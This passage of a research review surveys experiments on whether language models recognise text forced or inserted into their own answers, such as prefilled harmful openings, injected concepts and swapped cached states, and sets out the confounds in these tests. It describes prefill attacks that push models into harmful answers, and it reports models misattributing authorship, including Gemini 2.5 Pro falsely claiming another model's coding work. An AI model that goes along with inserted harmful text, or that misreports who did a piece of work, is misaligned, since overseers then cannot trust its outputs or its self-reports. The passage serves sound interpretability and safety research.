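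In the cases where the forced opening changed whether the answer was safe, the models said on average that they had meant 25.3% of the altered answers. It would be wrong to conclude that they recognised the other three quarters as altered. On the same requests, they said they had meant an average of only 48% of their unaltered answers, as the published figures for each model imply. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the difference:

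recognition gap = share of unaltered answers claimed − share of altered answers claimed

Qwen3-14B claimed 86.8% of its unaltered answers and 12.7% of its altered ones, a gap of 74.1 percentage points and the largest of any model. The gap was only 4.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the test. Gemma-3-4B had a gap of −9.2 points because it claimed a larger share of its altered answers than of its unaltered ones.

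In separate conversations, the experimenters asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" The table compares how four of the models replied to the two questions, over all 1,085 requests. In each cell, the first figure is for unaltered answers and the second is for answers with a forced opening.

| Model | Said it meant the answer | Denied tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% / 28.6% | 97.5% / 83.4% |
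| Qwen3-8B | 62.8% / 40.6% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% / 42.1% | 100% / 99.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% / 27.4% | 88.3% / 70.9% |

The two Qwen models distinguished altered from unaltered answers when asked about intention, but denied tampering almost every time. These responses are compatible, because a model that says "it was an accident" is attributing the words to its own slip rather than to someone else's insertion. But the denials don't indicate whether an answer was altered, since the models gave them whether or not anyone had forced its opening.

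Models can also learn to answer one of these questions without getting better at the other. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train nine of the models to claim unaltered answers and disown altered ones. On new requests, Llama-3.1-8B's gap rose from 20.7 points to between 63 and 67 for the question about intention, but fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3 for the question about tampering. If training had given Llama a general ability to recognise altered output, both gaps should have grown.

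The gap for intention might also arise without recognition. The altered answers were often harmful and the unaltered ones were mostly refusals, so a model could disown the harmful ones because of their content. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues made the models begin their answers with harmless text on unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. The gap disappeared in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but it persisted in Llama-3.1-8B and grew in the two larger Gemma models. Even the Gemma models may not have recognized who wrote the text, because they could have disowned a passage about photosynthesis for being an odd reply to an unrelated request.

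### Why the results differ

Balanced accuracy puts the main results on one scale. For Nguyen's experiment, it equals 50% plus half the recognition gap, if "it was an accident" counts as a report of alteration.

| Source | Model | Alteration | Question | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napa and colleagues | Four open-weight models | Second half of reasoning deleted | Was it modified? | Mostly near 50% |
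| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier answer inserted | Me or not me? | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning inserted | Me or not me? | 68% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning inserted | Me or not me, after reasoning | 96% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Opening forced | Meant or accident? | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Opening forced | Did anyone tamper? | 50% |

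The wording of the question makes a large difference. With different wording, Qwen3-14B fell from 71% to chance on the same answers, and Opus rose from about 70% to 96% on the same kind of insertion. But wording can't explain why Napa's models did so badly, because their instructions also mentioned tampering and let them reason before giving a verdict.

Differences between the models probably explain some of that gap. The Qwen and DeepSeek models that Wang and colleagues tested also almost never reported an insertion, so the two experiments agree where their model families overlap. The high scores come mainly from Claude. Nobody yet knows how Claude would do on Napa's edits, because outsiders can't write in its hidden reasoning. Rewriting an earlier answer in the conversation would allow a fairer comparison, since experimenters can do that with almost any model.

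The kind of alteration also matters. Models did best when the inserted text clashed with the words around it, as the rainforest sentence did, and worst when the alteration left little visible trace, as a paraphrase does. An inserted preference for blockbuster games lies in between. It fits the question and conflicts only with what the model would usually choose, so it should be a good test of self-monitoring.

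However, Wang and colleagues asked about authorship only after Opus had given its final choice. By then, any reader could see whether that choice contradicted the inserted answer. When Opus explained why it thought someone had inserted an earlier answer, about half of its explanations mentioned such a contradiction. Opus may have inferred from the conversation that something was wrong, as the inferential account suggests, without comparing the inserted answer with any earlier prediction. Asking before the model states its final choice would remove this clue.

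Later models may give different results, and developers' own tests don't always measure detection. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic notes a minor regression in "prefill susceptibility" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The test appears to measure how readily a model goes along with inserted text, which is closer to resistance than to detection. Since the two were almost uncorrelated in Wang's experiments, the regression is weak evidence about whether Sonnet 5 can tell that someone altered its output.

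## What a model's answer about authorship is based on

When Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" about an inserted passage, Wang and colleagues could check whether the answer was right, but not how the model had reached it. Opus might have used something it computed before the passage began, as a speaker compares her words with what she meant to say. Or it might have read the passage afterwards and judged that it looked wrong. The model's explanations can't show which it did, because models sometimes make up reasons for what they appear to have written. Researchers have therefore changed a model's internal states without changing the text, and varied who wrote the text while keeping the task the same.

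### Oddness, habits and plans

A model could go by general oddness, in which case it would find alterations as easily in another writer's text as in its own.

A model could also judge whether a passage fits its habits, such as the opinions it usually gives or the way it formats a list. It should then do better with its own text. But a person who had read many of its answers could make the same judgment, which doesn't require anything the model computed earlier in the conversation.

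Finally, a model could compare the passage with a stored plan. Changing the plan should then change the model's answer about authorship, even if the text of the conversation stays the same.

One insertion can fail all of these checks. When an experimenter forces a model to begin a harmful answer, the words are odd for an assistant, unlike the model's usual writing, and contrary to its plan to refuse. So a high detection rate on such answers doesn't show which check the model used.

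### Making a model accept a word it didn't choose

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the role of stored plans in nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks which word it thinks of.
2. The experimenter fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
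3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually reply that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the conversation with the same text, but adds a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal states while it processes the sentence, before the word appears.

To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's states just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The injection then changes each state *h* in the sentence to

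*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. Because the pattern comes from a moment when the model is about to discuss bread, it should resemble an intention to do so.

Lindsey used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model disowned the word in each reply. Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when Lindsey injected the matching pattern. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, though many of the other models showed smaller ones.

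To narrow down the cause, Lindsey injected the pattern for a random other word, which tested whether the injection had to match the inserted word or whether any disturbance would do. Injecting the right pattern after the inserted word, during the user's follow-up question, didn't make Opus 4.1 accept the word as its own. Lindsey also asked the model to repeat the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten what the model had read.

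The effect was strongest when Lindsey added the pattern at a layer (a stage of the network's computation) slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through. Injecting at that layer did not affect whether the model accepted an inserted word. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

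When Opus accepted an inserted word as its own, it also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it claimed the word, tried to justify it, and then withdrew the claim because the justification was so strange. Lindsey counted this reply as an acceptance.

Lindsey considers two ways a model could judge whether it meant a word. It could use only the text to work out again what it would have said, or it could look up the prediction it had already computed. Methods between these two are also possible, because a model can look up its earlier states from any layer. The injection result suggests that the model makes some use of those states, but the mechanism could be simple. Transformers contain attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier tokens by matching a "query" with a "key". Lindsey suggests that some may act as "concordance heads", in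 which the query represents the word that appeared and the key represents the word the model was likely to write. Such heads would help with ordinary prediction, where it is useful to know whether the latest word was expected, and they would not require any general view of the model's own thoughts.

The result also has an explanation that doesn't involve an intention. Adding the "bread" pattern to the sentence may make the model associate the sentence with bread. "Bread" would then be a sensible answer to the user's question, and a model that reconsidered the question would accept it. The repetition test can't rule this out, because a model could repeat the sentence perfectly and still associate it with bread.

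### Replacing the stored request

G. and Lindsey changed the stored states in another way. They told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer a question, check its answer for signs of this, and end with "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

The experiment used eight pairs of requests, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The two requests in each pair had the same number of tokens, so the cached states from one could replace those from the other without changing the text of the conversation.

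To cause a false alarm, the researchers let the model choose a food freely and then replaced its cached states for the open request with those for the haggis request. Without the replacement, the model correctly reported no prefill. With the replacement, it reported a prefill in each of the eight topics for at least one choice of when to make the replacement. Replacing the states from the first token of the answer caused a false alarm in five of the eight.

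To suppress a correct detection, the researchers began the answer to the open request with "Haggis is" and then replaced the states for that request with those for the haggis request, which matched the opening. They tested this on the five topics where a short opening reliably led to detection. Before the replacement, the model gave the "prefilled" verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.

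The replacement still changed Llama's verdict when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to examine that answer. By then, the cache already held everything the model had computed while writing, including any sign that the opening had conflicted with its plan. So Llama seems to compare the opening with its plan only when it has to give a verdict, rather than noticing a conflict as it writes and reporting it later.

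G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict depended on the internal representations of surprisal and entropy they had found earlier. They measured how the replacement changed the information that later tokens retrieved, and split this change into the part along those representations and the rest. Adding only the first part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the full effect. A model's higher entropy after an unplanned opening and its report of a prefill therefore have different causes. This is somewhat like Logan and Crump's typists, whose slowing had a different cause from their judgments of what they had typed.

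These tests show that the verdict depends on stored states and not just on the visible text. But the states for "Describe haggis" contain the request as well as any plan for answering it. The replacement makes it look as though the user asked about haggis and received an answer about pizza. Any reader would find that suspicious, without knowing what Llama had meant to write. The same kind of comparison could also explain the suppressed detections, because an answer about haggis suits a request to describe haggis.

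A better test would keep the request the same and change only the plan. For example, an earlier message might make the model likely to choose sushi instead of pizza when it reads "Think of a food". Experimenters could then transfer only the states for those four words. If the verdict still changed, a mismatch with the request couldn't explain it. The evidence so far also comes from one model and a handful of topics.

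Llama doesn't mention any such comparison when it explains its answers. Its instructions were to look for unusual phrasing or a change of style, and in one published example it called a phrase about a summer sky more elaborate than its usual language. The replacement tests suggest that its verdicts also depend on something else.

### A model's own reasoning and another's

If models compare text with their own plans or habits, they should find alterations more easily in their own writing than in another model's. Napa and colleagues tested this by giving each of their four reasoning models another model's reasoning on the same problem, edited half the time. On 200 general exam questions, no model did significantly better with its own reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 scored higher with other models' reasoning. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general ability to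 recognise abnormal reasoning, which would favour the oddness explanation.

However, the test was not very sensitive. With 200 questions in each condition, a difference under about ten percentage points would not have been significant. Accuracy was also usually close to 50%, which left little room for either condition to be worse than the other.

The result may be compatible with the experiments on stored plans. When a model reads "Think of a food", it may choose an answer before it writes anything. It is less likely to have a plan for the twentieth step of a long calculation, so deleting that step might not contradict anything it had stored.

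### Recognising a familiar style

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for evidence that a model can recognize its own style. They showed the model a text and the instructions given to its writer, then asked whether the model had written the text. They counted a judgment as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's text on the same task. The table compares the chat model with the base model, which had only been pretrained.

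| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of laws, Reddit posts and other texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every type except the Wikipedia answers, while the base model did not do better than chance on any type. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned during post-training what its own writing is like.

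In another version, the model saw two texts and chose the one it had written. It could often distinguish its writing from that of other chat models, but its texts were often longer. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, it lost most or all of this ability, though it could still tell its writing from a human's. The model may therefore recognise the style of chat assistants in general, which wouldn't help it much to detect an insertion written by another assistant.

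Surprisal doesn't explain these judgments either. The model's own texts usually had lower surprisal for it than human ones, including in 99% of pairs in the set with laws and Reddit posts. Yet its choices correlated only weakly with this difference, at most 0.16. It would usually have done better by always choosing the text with lower surprisal.

Ackerman and Panickssery then found a direction in the model's internal states that separated its correct claims of authorship from its correct denials. Pushing the states along this direction as the model answered could make it claim or deny writing almost any text. Removing the direction reduced its claims from about 50% to below 30%. When they instead added the direction to the states for the text itself, the model became more likely to judge that text to be its own.

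Cheerful, conversational texts matched this direction most closely, while unpleasant or very technical texts matched it least. So for this model, "I wrote this" seems to mean roughly "an assistant like me would write this". This supports the habits explanation for finished texts that a user shows to a model. It is weaker evidence about text inserted into an answer the model is still writing, because the model then also has a plan it could consult.

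A model may also have information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages and later asked them whether a human or an AI had written each one. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Opus at most 14%. Opus nearly always answered "human", but its confidence ratings partly separated AI messages from human ones, with a score of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the wording of the question, where 0.5 is chance. The models had written many of these messages to imitate particular students, so their usual style would have been a poor guide to authorship.

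Laubrock found a wider gap between internal states and answers in six open-weight model families. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, while the models' answers separated them poorly and often reversed the order. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average. A wrong answer about authorship is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal states lack the information.

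### Removing the tendency to refuse

Nguyen and colleagues took their question about intention from Lindsey's experiment. When models disowned their altered answers, their replies mostly mentioned safety or a lack of intent. About half of the Llama models' denials cited a policy, and about half of the Gemma models' denials attributed the answers to a failure of their safety protocols.

To find out whether the denials depended on the models' tendency to refuse, they used a direction in the internal states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If *r* is this direction, with length 1, they changed each weight matrix *W* that could write along it to

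*W*′ = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*

The model can then no longer add anything to its states along *r*, and it refuses far fewer harmful requests. Earlier work introduced this procedure to study refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues edited six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and measured their recognition gaps again. In cases where the forced opening had changed whether the answer was safe, the gap fell to within 6 percentage points of zero in every model. Qwen3-14B's gap fell from 74.1 points to almost zero.

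Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. Some of the effect may therefore come from damage to the model in general, although general test scores barely changed. The evidence is clearest for Gemma-3-27B, where the average gap was still 17.6 points after removing a random direction but only 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

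Nguyen and colleagues infer that the signal comes largely from the refusal mechanism. On this view, a model's answer depends on whether it would normally refuse the request, so the answer reflects habits or content rather than what the model had planned in this conversation.

But the plan explanation predicts the same result. An ordinary model plans to refuse a harmful request, so a forced harmful opening contradicts its plan. An edited model probably plans to comply, so the same opening fits its plan and gives it no reason to disown the answer. Experimenters could separate the explanations by removing the refusal direction only while the model answers the question about its intention, and not while it reads the request. Refusal also can't explain every model's answers, since the two larger Gemma models still showed the gap when the forced opening was harmless.

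### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's "injected thought" experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of intelligible replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the 30 or 50 trials without an injection. But Qwen named the correct concept in at most 13.9% of replies, and Llama in at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time.

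Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened inside them, but not what it was. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often make up plausible explanations for their own behaviour after the fact. Their conclusion is a form of the oddness explanation in which the oddness is in the model's internal states rather than its text.

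One version of the experiment also replaced the model's "Ok." near the beginning of the conversation with the name of a concept, such as "Bread." When nothing was injected, the replaced word never led either model to report an injected thought. When Lindsey asked his models whether they had meant an out-of-place word, they usually said no. The two results are compatible because the questions differ, but they show that a strange word in a model's turn doesn't automatically make the model report interference.

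Lederman and Mahowald first thought they had evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. In some tests, they asked a model that had received an injection whether another model had received one. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often as when they asked about itself, which suggests that the injection only made it more likely to agree. But at some earlier layers, it answered "yes" much more often about itself. They took this as a sign of direct access, because a model that only inferred an injection should have answered "yes" equally often in both cases.

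They later lost confidence in this argument. The question about another model had a much longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, its reports also became rare at those layers. A shorter prompt about another model produced many more false reports, though often still fewer than the question about the model itself. The remaining difference gives some support to direct access, but the answers depend so much on wording that it is hard to know how much. At one setting, Qwen agreed in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands.

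### Whether a rebuilt plan is an intention

Even if better tests confirmed that models compare their answers with stored plans, it would still be unclear whether those plans were intentions, because rereading the request would produce the same plan, even in a second copy of the model that had written nothing.

The plan is arguably an intention because it does much of what an intention does. The model forms it before the answer, it helps determine the answer, and the model can check the answer against it. Recomputing the plan doesn't change its content. Similarly, a person who writes down a decision and reads the note the next day is still checking what she did against her intention.

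The objection to treating the model's plan as an intention is that the sampler makes the final choice, so the plan may not contain it. Suppose a model reads "Think of a food" and is 60% likely to choose pizza and 40% likely to choose sushi. If the sampler draws "sushi" and an experimenter changes it to "pizza", the altered answer fits the plan better than the original did. Unlike the person's note of what she decided, the plan records only what the model was likely to decide. The plan works better as an intention when the model strongly favours one answer.

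Definitions of introspection differ on a similar point. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. A report based on a stored plan could qualify. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Llama has an advantage over a different model, which would have to guess which food Llama tends to choose, but a second copy of Llama would do just as well. A model can therefore use a plan to tell whether an answer is the kind it would have given, but not whether it actually gave that answer.

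### Comparator and inferential accounts

The Lund experimenters changed the word that speakers heard and had to assume what the speakers had intended. Lindsey instead kept the word the same and used injection to try to change the intention. If models judged authorship only from the words in front of them, the injection should have made no difference. It did make a difference, which supports a comparator account, at least in part.

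The late replacement in Llama fits the inferential account better in one respect. The model produces its answer when asked, using whatever its cache contains at that moment, and nothing it registered while writing seems to prevent a wrong answer. A comparator theorist can accept this and say that the comparison happens late. A late comparison would be a poor model of how speakers catch errors within a few hundred milliseconds, but it could still be a comparison.

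As in the dispute over the speech exchange, the inferential account can explain either result by treating the stored plan as one piece of evidence among several. With a language model, experimenters can measure how much each piece counts. They could vary the strength of Lindsey's injection and, separately, how well the inserted word suits the sentence. If a strong injection made a model accept even a senseless word, the stored state would be counting for more than the text. If acceptance depended mainly on whether the word made sense, the result would favor the inferential account. Opus's reply about "bread" suggests that both matter, since Opus first claimed the word and then withdrew the claim when it couldn't find a good reason for having said it.

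## Confounds: what can pass for self-monitoring

A model can correctly answer "not me" without tracking who wrote the text. It may be responding to a change of style, a hint in the question or a formatting mark that the experimenters overlooked. These cues are confounds, meaning factors other than the one under study that change the result. Some confounds make a model seem better at monitoring itself than it is, and others hide an ability it has. Six of the main ones also affect experiments on people, and eight are new with language models.

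### Inserted text in the wrong style

Speakers at Lund detected more of the badly timed word exchanges than the well-timed ones. Timing isn't an issue for inserted text, but its style can also reveal that it was inserted. Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted opinions while keeping the position and arguments the same. They also compared opinions that opposed the tested model's preference with opinions that supported it.

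The table gives an odds ratio for each change, which is the factor by which the change multiplies the odds of detection or resistance. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate from 20% to 54%.

| Model | Detection, opposing opinion | Detection, rephrased text | Resistance, opposing opinion | Resistance, rephrased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
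| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 0.6 |

In the Claude models, detection depended more on style than on the opinion, while resistance depended mostly on the opinion. Under a second statistical method, the estimated effect of style on Opus's resistance was close to zero. Gemini's detection didn't depend on style.

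Text that a model wrote itself can still differ from its usual style, because an instruction to argue for a given option changes how the model writes. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test after showing each model five of its own ordinary answers to imitate. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for inserted openings and from 9% to 0% for earlier answers. Sonnet's fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for openings. The inserted opinions still opposed the models' preferences, so detection should have held up better if the models had been comparing them with a stored plan. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and Opus did much better in other tests when it could reason.

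Very odd styles had the opposite effect. Gemma 3 27B reported only 1.0% of the insertions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in capital letters, but 95.7% of those rewritten in "uwu" style, a cutesy internet baby talk. So a model that never reports ordinary insertions may still be able to report more obvious ones. Wang and colleagues caution that such text may also draw a model into role-play.

Rephrasing can leave traces of its own. In the test with replaced conversation turns, several models found paraphrases and imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements. Experimenters who paraphrase the inserted text should therefore paraphrase the unaltered text too.

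### Warnings and leading questions

A question about tampering can prompt a model to look for it, just as a speaker who has caught one exchange will look for others. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts of coding tasks that they or other models had carried out, and asked who had produced the assistant's side. Claude Opus 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% with a plain question, and 86.3% when the question included an explanation of how prefills work and a list of signs to look for, such as unfamiliar phrasing. When the question didn't mention insertion, most models scored near chance.

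Extra help in the question didn't always improve accuracy. Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on the coding transcripts with the plain question, but 52.2% with a question that named the attack and invited it to reason first. A similar question had raised its accuracy on inserted opinions. Testing only one wording could therefore make the same model look competent or incapable.

A more informative question may make a model more sensitive to tampering, or just more willing to report it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that separated these effects. The experimenters added a concept to a model's internal states, removed it, and asked the model whether they had added one. Explaining how the model might access its earlier states raised its rate of correct reports to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. The explanation must therefore have improved the model's sensitivity.

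### A general tendency to say yes

A model can appear to detect an alteration because the alteration makes it more likely to say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues found this in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) when they repeated the "injected thought" experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, adding each concept while the model processed a single sentence.

They measured the model's preference by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "YES" to that of "NO". Without an injection, this was −3.96, so "YES" had only about 2% of the two answers' combined probability. They counted a detection when the injection raised the log-odds above this level. Accuracy was highest, at 97.3%, with a strong injection at the first layer.

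They then repeated the injections but asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the same best case, the log-odds of "YES" rose by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the question about the injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the apparent detection was entirely a bias towards "yes".

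Asking which sentence received an injection, instead of whether there was one, removes the bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers. The model therefore had information about the injections, although its yes-or-no answers had given no evidence of it. But an injected sentence may stand out from the others, so the model may have detected only that something was odd.

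A general bias towards answering "yes" may not explain reports of injected concepts from every model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how injected concepts lead a model to report them, and concludes that its results are hard to reconcile with such a bias. The concepts activate features in early layers, which suppress later features that normally favour answering "No".

Some models have the opposite bias. The Qwen models that almost always denied tampering still did so when Nguyen and colleagues gave them a gullible, self-doubting persona. But Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

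### Difficult tasks, missing trials and other writers

Critics of the Lund researchers argued that the Stroop test left speakers too little attention for monitoring. The task can also interfere with a model's performance. Napa and colleagues' models often did worse when they had to flag edits while still reasoning, and the team suspects this is because models follow instructions less reliably while reasoning than in a final answer.

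In Cetoli's benchmark, the alteration could also corrupt the model's report of it. The program kept replacing "the" when a model tried to comment on the odd word. It made an exception for "the" in quotation marks so that models could name the missing word. But Qwen2.5-32B wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern", and one of those two lanterns may have been "the". Experimenters can avoid this by stopping the alteration before they ask the model about it.

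Scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. When Wang and colleagues asked models to mark the foreign sentences in a replaced turn, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, although it was worse than chance at telling replaced turns from original ones. Since the whole turn was usually foreign, a model could do well simply by marking many sentences.

The dispute over the Lund results was largely about which trials to exclude, and exclusions matter in tests of models too. Cetoli left out answers in which a model never wrote "the", which removed between 0% and 15% of trials, depending on the model. These were probably short answers, so the benchmark gives less weight to concise models' brief replies. Wang and colleagues removed inserted text if another model couldn't tell which option the text favoured. Where the inserted reasoning opposed the model's preference, this removed 51 of DeepSeek V3's 346 questions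 but one of Opus 4.5's 652. The vaguer insertions may have been harder to detect or resist, so leaving them out could have raised DeepSeek's scores.

The Lund experiment also had no condition with a stranger's voice. The equivalent for a model is to make the same alteration in another model's text. Napa and colleagues did this and found no advantage for a model's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues found something similar with replaced conversation turns. Six of the models they tested had also written replacement turns, but for any given model, the replacements were about equally hard to detect whoever had written them. The models seem to have detected a poor fit with the conversation rather than a particular writer.

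### Objectionable content and artificial errors

The remaining confounds are new with language models, or at least much more serious there. One is content that a model would reject no matter who wrote it. Inserting opinions that the model already holds partly controls for this, because disagreement with the conclusion can't then explain a detection. But the model may still object to the supporting arguments. In 57% of its explanations of why it thought an opening was foreign, Opus mentioned experiences or preferences that it said it didn't have, such as a taste for chewy sweets. It might have objected to the same claims from any AI.

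The harmless openings that Nguyen and colleagues used were off-topic, which made them odd in another way. A better insertion might be an answer that the model itself gives in, say, a third of its runs. The model would have no general reason to reject that answer, but it would still differ from the one the model had just given.

Inserted errors can also be easier to recognise than a model's natural ones. The models that Wu and colleagues trained on inserted errors often missed natural errors of the same form. Qwen2.5 did best at recognising natural errors in multiplication, catching 78% of them compared with 100% of the inserted ones. But it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. An experiment that uses only inserted errors can greatly overstate how well a model would correct its own. Testing the model on wrong steps collected from its own runs avoids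 this problem.

### Traces left by the software

The software that runs an experiment can mark foreign text without the experimenters knowing. Wang and colleagues used a testing program called Inspect to save and reload transcripts. When Inspect reloaded messages written by GPT-5.2, it sometimes added a hidden tag containing an encoded identifier. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the model being tested received it.

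Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning the messages. On chat conversations, its attribution rate, apparently the share of transcripts it disowned, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding tasks, the rate was slightly lower with the tags. Experimenters can find such marks by reading the raw requests sent to the model, and can guard against unknown ones by saving and reloading the unaltered text the same way as the altered text.

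A model's explanations don't reliably show which features affected its answer. When Opus explained why it thought its reasoning was foreign, it cited unusual structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly the visible tag that opened the reasoning. But at least some of the unaltered answers had the same tag, and Opus almost never called those foreign, so something else must have helped it tell the two apart.

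Inserted text can also end partway through a token. Suppose "Canberra" is a single token and an inserted passage ends with "Canb". The model will rarely have seen that fragment followed by the rest of the word, because in training the whole word was one token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are you going to finish that?* that when text ended partway through a token, leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when the text ended at a token boundary. Ending on a whole word doesn't always prevent this, since up to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese don't match token boundaries.

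A thousandfold drop in a token's probability adds ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, to its surprisal. This would raise the average over the eight tokens Cetoli measured after each swap by about 0.86 nats, more than any of the 19 models showed. Cetoli's program checked for word boundaries, so broken tokens probably don't explain those results. But in a less careful experiment, one broken token could look like a strong reaction to tampering. Experimenters can prevent this by removing the incomplete token and letting the model write it in full.

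### Credit for success

Some models are more likely to claim work as their own if it succeeded. Wang and colleagues found this mainly in GPT-5.2 and Gemini on coding tasks. In one case, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and the test had passed, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

A model that tends to claim successful transcripts as its own and disown failed ones can appear to recognise its own output if it succeeds more often than the other models. Suppose it solves 80% of its tasks, the others solve 50%, and it always follows this tendency. It will correctly label 80% of its own transcripts and 50% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%, without recognising anything. If it succeeded less often than the others, the same tendency would push its score below 50%. Comparing successes only with successes, and failures only with failures,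 removes the effect.

### Learned answers

Language models may have been trained on accounts of what people usually say in altered-feedback experiments, whereas human speakers rarely know this when they take part. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that training data include demonstrations of introspection, which a model could imitate without examining its own states.

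Training can also directly teach a model to disown an answer afterwards if its opening was forced. When Nguyen and colleagues trained models to do this, most of them also became more likely to comply with harmful openings. The largest increase was 28.6 percentage points, in Gemma-3-27B.

A report that depends on training may still be genuine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the pathway behind reports of injected concepts was absent before post-training, but the trained model's reports did depend on its internal states. One way to check for a memorised answer is to reword the question, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their question about tampering. A stronger test is to alter the internal states while keeping the text the same, as in the experiments on stored plans.

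### Judge models and question sets

Researchers often use other models to classify thousands of replies, and these judges make mistakes. Cetoli told the judges which word had replaced "the", so they may have read ambiguous remarks as awareness of a swap. All three judges were among the 19 models tested. Cetoli used a majority vote to limit favouritism, but had no human labels to check the judges' classifications against.

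The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used for the question about intention was 94.2% accurate on held-out replies. If its errors were equally common for every kind of reply, they would shrink a real difference between replies that followed an alteration and those that didn't by about 12%, and if they were more common after an alteration, they could create a difference where none existed. Researchers should hide from the judges which replies followed an alteration, and have people label a sample of each kind.

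Different question sets can also distort comparisons between models. Wang and colleagues tested each model only on questions where its preference was stable, so one model's set may have been easier than another's. This selection probably also raised resistance, since Opus resisted more when its preference was more stable. A comparison between models should use only the questions where every model's preference was stable, if enough remain.

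### Which way each confound works

The table shows each confound's most likely effect on apparent self-monitoring. "Inflates" means a model seems to monitor itself better than it does, and "hides" means the reverse.

| Confound | Origin | Likely effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
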